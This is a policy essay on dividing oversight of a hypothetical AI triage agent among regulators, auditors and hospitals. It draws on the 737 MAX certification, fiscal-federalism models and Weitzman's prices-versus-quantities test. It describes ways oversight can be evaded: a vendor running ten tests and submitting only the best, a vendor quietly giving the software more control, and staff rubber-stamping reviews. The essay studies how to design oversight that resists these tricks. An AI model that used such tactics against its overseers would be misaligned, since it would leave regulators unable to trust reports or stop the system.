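The new American proposals for private AI auditors would mostly let developers choose their own auditors. A central fund could make auditors less dependent on developers without making every auditor a public employee.

An auditor paid independently of the vendor may still rely on the vendor's data. Suppose the triage agent misranks two emergencies in 1,000, twice the permitted rate. The agent would still have a 14% chance of making no mistakes in a test of 1,000 emergencies. If the vendor runs ten such tests on different records and submits only the best result, there is a 77% chance that the result will be a perfect score. This could mislead the regulator even if each test were honest. The regulator can prevent this by requiring the vendor to register every test before running it, or by choosing the records itself.

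### The Boeing 737 MAX

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of a regulator depending on a company for both staff and information. American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees and managed their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a House committee later obtained, 39% of those surveyed said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

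The MAX included new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing first told the FAA that the software would move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but some of the FAA officials who needed to know didn't learn of the change. The FAA also let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

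*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case as the regulator letting the manufacturer check its own aircraft. That is broadly right, but the FAA did review part of the design. Its review failed partly because the agency lacked an accurate account of what had changed. The triage agent's regulator would have the same problem if it approved a modest caution setting and the vendor later gave the software more control without drawing attention to the change.

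The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself instead of delegating it. Congress kept delegation, but in 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

The case also shows why it helps to have more than one body that can stop a product. Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's certification, so its mistake affected other countries too. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU on 12 March, while the FAA waited until 13 March. The FAA may have delayed out of loyalty to an American manufacturer or because, as it said, it needed evidence linking the crashes.

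### Who can contest a decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that nobody controls an AI system unless an identifiable person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the system in time. That person must also answer for failing to act. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that it hasn't given them the power to stop anything. They propose paying overseers from a fund shared by several developers and letting them halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a set level of capability. The developer could not dismiss these overseers.

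Overseers who have the power to stop something may not use it. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record their decisions not to act as well as their decisions to act. They also want every developer to state who can stop its systems and whether anyone has used or tested that power.

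These proposals remain untested. The paper supports them with 50 historical examples, such as referees and quarantine, which illustrate the idea but don't show how often it works. Three of its authors develop tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the subject. As the paper acknowledges, a developer could withdraw from a voluntary contract just when a supervisor wanted to stop it. If one person must be named as responsible, a hospital might also name the nurse who confirmed a ranking when the vendor's update had caused the error. To prevent this, the record would have to show who supplied the evidence and who raised objections, as the paper recommends.

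Laux draws on democratic theory, which has long recommended designing institutions for officials who may be incompetent or dishonest. He derives six principles for the oversight of AI. Overseers should give evidence that they can do the job, serve for limited terms and make important decisions in groups. No institution should hold too much power, people should be able to challenge decisions, and the public should be able to see how oversight works. Some of these principles conflict. Limited terms, for example, can remove an experienced auditor. Laux also distinguishes overseers who help make a decision, such as the nurse, from those who review it later, such as an auditor or an appeal body. The nurse needs medical training and time to disagree with the agent, while the auditor may need to know more about statistics than medicine.

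North Carolina's agencies must tell people when an AI system was involved in a decision, but this does little for them if they can't challenge the decision. The EU's final AI Act lets people complain to a national authority and, for some decisions, demand an explanation from the deployer. Neither right guarantees that the authority will change the decision.

Unequal access to appeals can also make a regulator lenient. The triage agent's vendor has lawyers who can challenge an order immediately, while patients may never hear that a regulator considered acting and decided not to. If the vendor contests half the orders against it and patients contest one in 100 decisions not to act, a regulator that wants to avoid appeals will issue fewer orders. An independent office that could appeal on patients' behalf would reduce this imbalance.

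### Concentrated power behind many institutions

Four regulators, three auditors and 200 hospitals might all oversee the triage agent using logs that only the vendor can produce. The vendor would then decide what most of the overseers could find out, even though control would be formally distributed.

In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s, the feminist writer Jo Freeman argued that political groups without formal leaders usually have informal ones, and that members can't remove these leaders because they officially hold no position. Online organisations that let members vote with digital tokens have a similar problem. In 2022 the analysis firm Chainalysis found that in several large organisations of this kind, less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the votes.

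Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* applies this concern to proposals that affected communities should govern AI. It warns that an organised minority can take over, because the people who attend meetings are often activists and professionals rather than a cross-section of those affected. If all 200 hospitals could vote on the triage agent's settings but only 20 sent a representative, 11 votes would decide the settings for all 200.

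The essay favours spreading power among existing institutions, such as medical licensing bodies, insurers and public purchasers, so that developers have to satisfy several of them. It concedes that a few companies would still build the leading models. These institutions also have their own interests. A professional body might call a safe product dangerous because the product threatens its members' jobs, and an insurer might care about missed emergencies only when patients can sue.

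Defenders of central control can reply that one visible body is easier to hold responsible than several. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist No. 70* (1788) that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility." If a single regulator approved the triage agent, an injured patient would know whom to sue, a journalist would know whose records to request, and voters could punish the government that appointed its head. With four regulators, each might truthfully say that another had approved the part that failed.

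This is a strong argument for making somebody clearly responsible for each decision, but a central body can be hard to hold to account. American courts will often review a regulator's order, but since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) they have generally presumed that they can't review its refusal to enforce the law. Voters judge a government on many issues, so a badly run AI regulator may never affect an election. Greater electoral control can also distort the regulator's work, as the American governors' influence over bank closures suggests. Giving the regulator's head a fixed term would reduce that influence but also make it harder for voters to remove a head who had failed them.

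## Deciding which functions to centralise

A country can assign each function of overseeing the triage agent to whichever body is likely to do it best, rather than choosing between one regulator and several for every function. Economists who study federal countries have worked for decades on the similar problem of whether national, regional or local governments should run schools, set taxes or limit pollution.

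The standard starting point is the decentralisation theorem in Wallace Oates's *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). It concerns a public service that costs the same whoever provides it and whose benefits stay within each locality. If every local government provides the amount that suits its residents best, the result is at least as good as any single amount that a central government could provide everywhere, because each locality could have chosen that uniform amount and would choose a different one only if it suited its residents better.

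The theorem assumes that a central government treats every place alike. *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 2002) gives two reasons to expect this. A central agency rarely knows what people in each place want, and even if it did, it would face political pressure to treat everyone equally. Software makes uniformity less necessary in practice, since the vendor can store 200 different settings on one server, but somebody still has to find out what the settings should be.

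Local choice works less well when one locality's decisions affect others. *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) puts greenhouse gases at one extreme, because their harm depends only on total world emissions, which no locality can control. It puts drinking water at the other, because its quality matters almost entirely to the people who drink it. Most pollution falls between these extremes, as do the triage agent's referrals to shared clinics.

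### A simple model of the choice

The following model is an illustration, not an estimate. Let *x* be the strictness with which a hospital oversees its copy of the agent, measured as the number of borderline referrals out of every ten that a nurse reviews. Hospital *i* does best for itself at *x* = θᵢ, which depends on its patients and staff. Each unit of strictness also gives other institutions a benefit *s*, because fewer people take up clinic places they don't need. The loss to society is

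(*x* − θᵢ)² − *s*·*x*.

A hospital that ignores its effect on others chooses θᵢ, but the best choice for everyone is θᵢ + *s*/2. Any other choice adds a loss equal to the square of its distance from that value, so local choice adds a loss of *s*²/4 per hospital.

A regulator that has to set one level of strictness for all hospitals should choose the average of θᵢ plus *s*/2. This level takes full account of the spillover but ignores the differences between hospitals. The resulting loss per hospital is Var(θ), the variance of their needs. If half the hospitals need a strictness of 3 and half need 7, the loss is 4 per hospital.

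| | Hospital that needs 3 | Hospital that needs 7 | Average extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 3, best for everyone | 4.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| *s* = 3, local choice | 3 | 7 | 2.25 |
| *s* = 3, uniform rule | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| *s* = 5, best for everyone | 5.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| *s* = 5, local choice | 3 | 7 | 6.25 |
| *s* = 5, uniform rule | 7.5 | 7.5 | 4 |

Local choice is better when the spillover *s* is 3, and the uniform rule is better when it is 5. The two work equally well at *s* = 4, which is twice the standard deviation of the hospitals' needs.

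Under bounded rationality, hospitals can misjudge their own needs, with error variance *v*ₗ, and the regulator can misjudge the right uniform level, with error variance *v*ᵣ. The expected loss is then *s*²/4 + *v*ₗ under local choice and Var(θ) + *v*ᵣ under the uniform rule. Suppose *s* = 3, Var(θ) = 4, and hospitals are typically wrong by 1.5 and the regulator by 0.5, so that *v*ₗ = 2.25 and *v*ᵣ = 0.25. The loss is 4.5 under local choice and 4.25 under the uniform rule, so the regulator's better judgement is enough to reverse the result in favour of the uniform rule.

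The regulator could also write one rule for each type of hospital, which would eliminate the loss if it classified every hospital correctly. But a misclassified hospital would be 4 units from its best level, a loss of 16, so a single rule would be better if the regulator misclassified more than a quarter of hospitals.

### Charging for the spillover

The regulator can do better than either option if it pays each hospital *s* for every unit of strictness. The hospital then counts the benefit to others as its own and chooses θᵢ + *s*/2. The regulator needs to know *s*, but not what any individual hospital requires. The payment serves the same function as prices in Hayek's account. A charge for each needless referral could have a similar effect.

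The regulator doesn't have to get the amount exactly right, because any payment above zero and below twice the correct amount is better than none. If *s* is really 5 and the regulator pays 3, each hospital ends up one unit from the best level, and the loss per hospital is 1, compared with 6.25 without a payment. The regulator may also have to pay every hospital the same amount even when their effects on others differ. If *s* is 2 for half the hospitals and 8 for the rest, a single payment of 5 leaves a loss of 2.25 per hospital. Oates notes that different charges for different places are hard to calculate and harder to impose politically.

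Studies of pollution show how much the best arrangement depends on the problem. Dinan and colleagues, cited by Oates, examined a US national standard for a group of drinking-water contaminants. They estimated that households on the smallest water systems could lose $650 a year or more, because treatment costs far more per household on those systems. Benefits exceeded costs only for the largest size class of systems.

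*Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers* (Banzhaf and Chupp, 2010) reached nearly the opposite result in a simulation of air pollution from US power plants. An ideal policy would bring $59.7 billion in benefits. The country would lose 31.5% of that if each state considered only its own residents, but only 0.2% under the best uniform national policy. Although the benefits of cleaner air varied by a factor of 5.7 between states, pollution that crossed state lines mattered more.

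Banzhaf and Chupp's uniform policy was a single price on pollution, so plants in different states could cut their emissions by different amounts. The study is therefore better evidence for a central charge than for a uniform standard. They also assume that the national government chooses the best possible price, though they acknowledge that actual US policy did too little to control pollution.

### When a fixed limit is better

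The payment works well in the model because each unit of strictness brings others the same benefit. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), examined the more general case, in which a regulator uncertain about costs must either name a price or order a fixed quantity. He found that the advantage of the price is approximately

Δ = σ²(C″ + B″) / (2C″²).

σ² is the variance of the regulator's uncertainty about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises, and B″, normally negative, is the rate at which marginal benefit changes. The price is the better choice when Δ is positive. In the hospital model, C″ = 2, B″ = 0 and σ² = 16, so Δ = 4, which equals the loss from the uniform rule.

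Crowding at clinics is different because a few extra patients do little harm while there are free places, but much more once the clinics are full. If B″ = −3, Δ falls to −2 and a fixed quantity is better. Weitzman's extreme example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them would waste money, but offering a price could be disastrous if too few aircraft arrived.

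A price becomes more attractive when it applies to many independent institutions, because unexpectedly strict hospitals offset unexpectedly lax ones. With 200 independent hospitals, Δ in this example rises from −2 to 3.97. If all their needs change together, Δ stays at −2. This is more likely when the hospitals share an AI product, since one update can change what every hospital needs to check. In *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) extended the analysis to governments that react to one another, and found that the original test still identifies each government's best choice if their uncertainties are independent.

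A regulator can sometimes fix a total and let local bodies decide how to divide it. Oates describes a group of US states that capped nitrogen oxide emissions, gave each state a share to divide among its own plants, and let the plants trade. Preliminary results for 1999 showed larger cuts than the programme required. An earlier agreement had covered only the Northeast, although some reductions in states outside it cost less than a tenth as much. Specialist clinics could similarly give each hospital a share of the places for non-urgent patients and let hospitals exchange places. Urgent patients would have to be exempt, or a hospital might turn one away after using up its share.

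### Strategic behaviour and catastrophic losses

Suppose the regulator has no money for payments, so it asks each hospital what strictness it needs and adds *s*/2. With *s* = 5, a hospital that needs 7 can report 4.5 and receive the 7 it wanted. If every hospital does this, each gets the strictness it would have chosen for itself, but with more paperwork.

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models this problem in a company whose divisional managers know local conditions but favour their own divisions. An independent headquarters is the best decision-maker when the managers are biased enough and coordination matters enough. It may even be better informed than the managers, because they tell headquarters more than they tell each other. Putting one division in charge can work if it knows more than the others and the managers' bias is small.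 The vendor of the triage agent knows more about the software than its customers do, but its interest in sales makes it a poor choice to decide for everyone. In the model, a greater need for coordination also makes communication with headquarters worse, so a regulator may receive the least reliable reports when it most needs to coordinate.

If the regulator pays hospitals, it doesn't have to ask them what they need, but it gives them a reason to fake whatever it pays for. If it paid for nurses' reviews, a hospital could have one nurse click "reviewed" 300 times an hour. A charge based on the clinics' own count of needless referrals would be harder to evade, though it might discourage hospitals from referring patients who need a specialist.

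The model also assumes that regional governments act in their residents' interests, but they may relax their rules to attract companies. Oates found little evidence of such a "race to the bottom" in American environmental policy. Studies of the 1980s, when the federal government gave states more responsibility, found no general decline in environmental quality or spending on pollution control. But in one survey, 88% of state environmental officials said concern about where companies would locate affected their decisions. This evidence is old and concerns factories. A software vendor can leave a market more easily than a manufacturer can move a plant, so the pressure on AI regulators could be greater.

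*Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that larger spillovers can make local control more attractive. This can happen when local governments already spend more on a service than a central government would, because residents also benefit from their neighbours' spending.

The model's squared loss describes catastrophes poorly. Suppose a corrupted message could spread to all 200 hospitals if any one of them set its protections too low, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so. There is then an 87% chance that at least one will. A payment might reduce the chance at each hospital, but the regulator should also set a minimum level of protection, like a federal floor.

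### Allocating the triage agent's oversight

The table applies these considerations to five functions. The entries are judgements about the invented case, and a regulator would have to replace them with measurements.

| Function | Differences between institutions | Effects on others | Who should perform it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the shared model | Small | Large | A central laboratory |
| Approving local uses | Large | Moderate | Each institution, above a central minimum |
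| Pooling incidents | Small for the basic facts | Large | A central office, with full records kept locally |
| Emergency stops | Large at first, small once a fault has spread | Small at first, then large | Institutions for their own copies; the vendor for all copies, under a public duty |
| Remedies for individuals | Large | Usually small | A local body independent of the institution, with a national appeal |

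A hospital that tested the shared model would pay the full cost of a result that was also useful to 199 others, so too few hospitals would test it. Oates makes the same argument for national research on pollution. Each hospital should do its own testing instead if hospitals adapted their copies so much that one hospital's result revealed little about the others. The laboratory could check this by predicting the error rate at ten hospitals and comparing its predictions with the actual rates. A second laboratory would be worth adding only if it used a different method.

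Hospitals should decide whether to use the agent at night or for children, because they know their staff and patients. In the model with *s* = 3 and a regulator who is typically wrong by 0.5, this holds unless hospitals are typically wrong by more than about 1.4. Small hospitals' errors might well be larger than that. The regulator could publish a default for small hospitals and let one depart from it after showing that it can assess the agent itself. The regulator should decide for hospitals in general if spillovers are large and it can't charge for them.

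Incident reports should go into one pool because pooling them can reveal faults too rare for a single hospital to recognise. The regulator needs a common definition of an incident and a few required facts about each one, not every medical record. If hospitals began hiding incidents because the regulator that runs the pool could also fine them, a separate body without enforcement powers should run it. If a leak of the pooled data would do more harm than the pool prevents, each hospital should run the same analysis on its own records and send only the totals.

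Who should order an emergency stop depends on how far the fault has spread, so hospitals should be able to switch off their own copies on less evidence than is required for a general stop of every copy. There would be no case for a general stop if the copies couldn't exchange messages, the vendor released updates in stages, and the hospitals shared no other component. If a fault could spread in seconds, the vendor's software would have to pause every copy automatically, because no hospital or official could react in time.

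Remedies depend on what happened to a particular person, so a local body should hear the case, independent of the hospital or benefits agency that made the mistake. A central scheme works better when one fault has harmed many people in the same way. If an update wrongly flagged 5,000 applications for sickness support, and each hearing took half a day, separate hearings would take 2,500 days. A national tribunal could rule once that the update was faulty, restore the payments, and leave only unusual losses to local hearings.

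Dividing the work this way can delay or lose findings, because they have to pass between bodies. A report might go from a hospital to the incident pool, then to the laboratory, the regulator and the vendor. If each of the four handovers took three days and lost 10% of findings, only 66% would reach the vendor, after 12 days. For a small product with few customers, one competent regulator could easily do better than five well-chosen bodies.

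### Published hybrid frameworks for AI

Several recent works also recommend or describe a mix of central and distributed control. Schiff (2026) observes in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* that governance may be centralised to different degrees at the company, national and global levels. He compares possible AI regimes with those for aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software. These comparisons can suggest designs, but the success of aviation rules doesn't show that similar rules would work for a product that changes every month.

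*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a "federalized, polycentric governance architecture". It treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes that each be subject to checks by the others. The paper presents this as a claim about how the systems function, not that they are persons. A vendor could still use the idea to shift blame onto its product. The paper describes its arguments as "largely conceptual".

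*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) combines Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources with a theory of how organisations evolve. Its equation divides a change in average performance into the effects of competition between groups and within them, with separate terms for people and AI agents. In principle, a regulator could use the equation to study which local rules spread and whether those rules improve results. This would require comparable performance figures from many groups, which AI regulators don't yet have.

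Reid and colleagues' tiers are closer to a working method because they identify who can act on each risk, but they are an analytical framework and do not include policy recommendations.

None of this work is evidence that hybrid oversight of AI performs better than the alternatives. There appear to be no published studies comparing the harm from similar AI systems under hybrid, central and distributed arrangements, and no estimates of the two quantities on which the simple model depends, the spillover and the variation in local needs. A regulator could begin to measure both by letting 20 hospitals choose their own settings, recording how much the choices differed, and counting how many clinic places each additional review saved.
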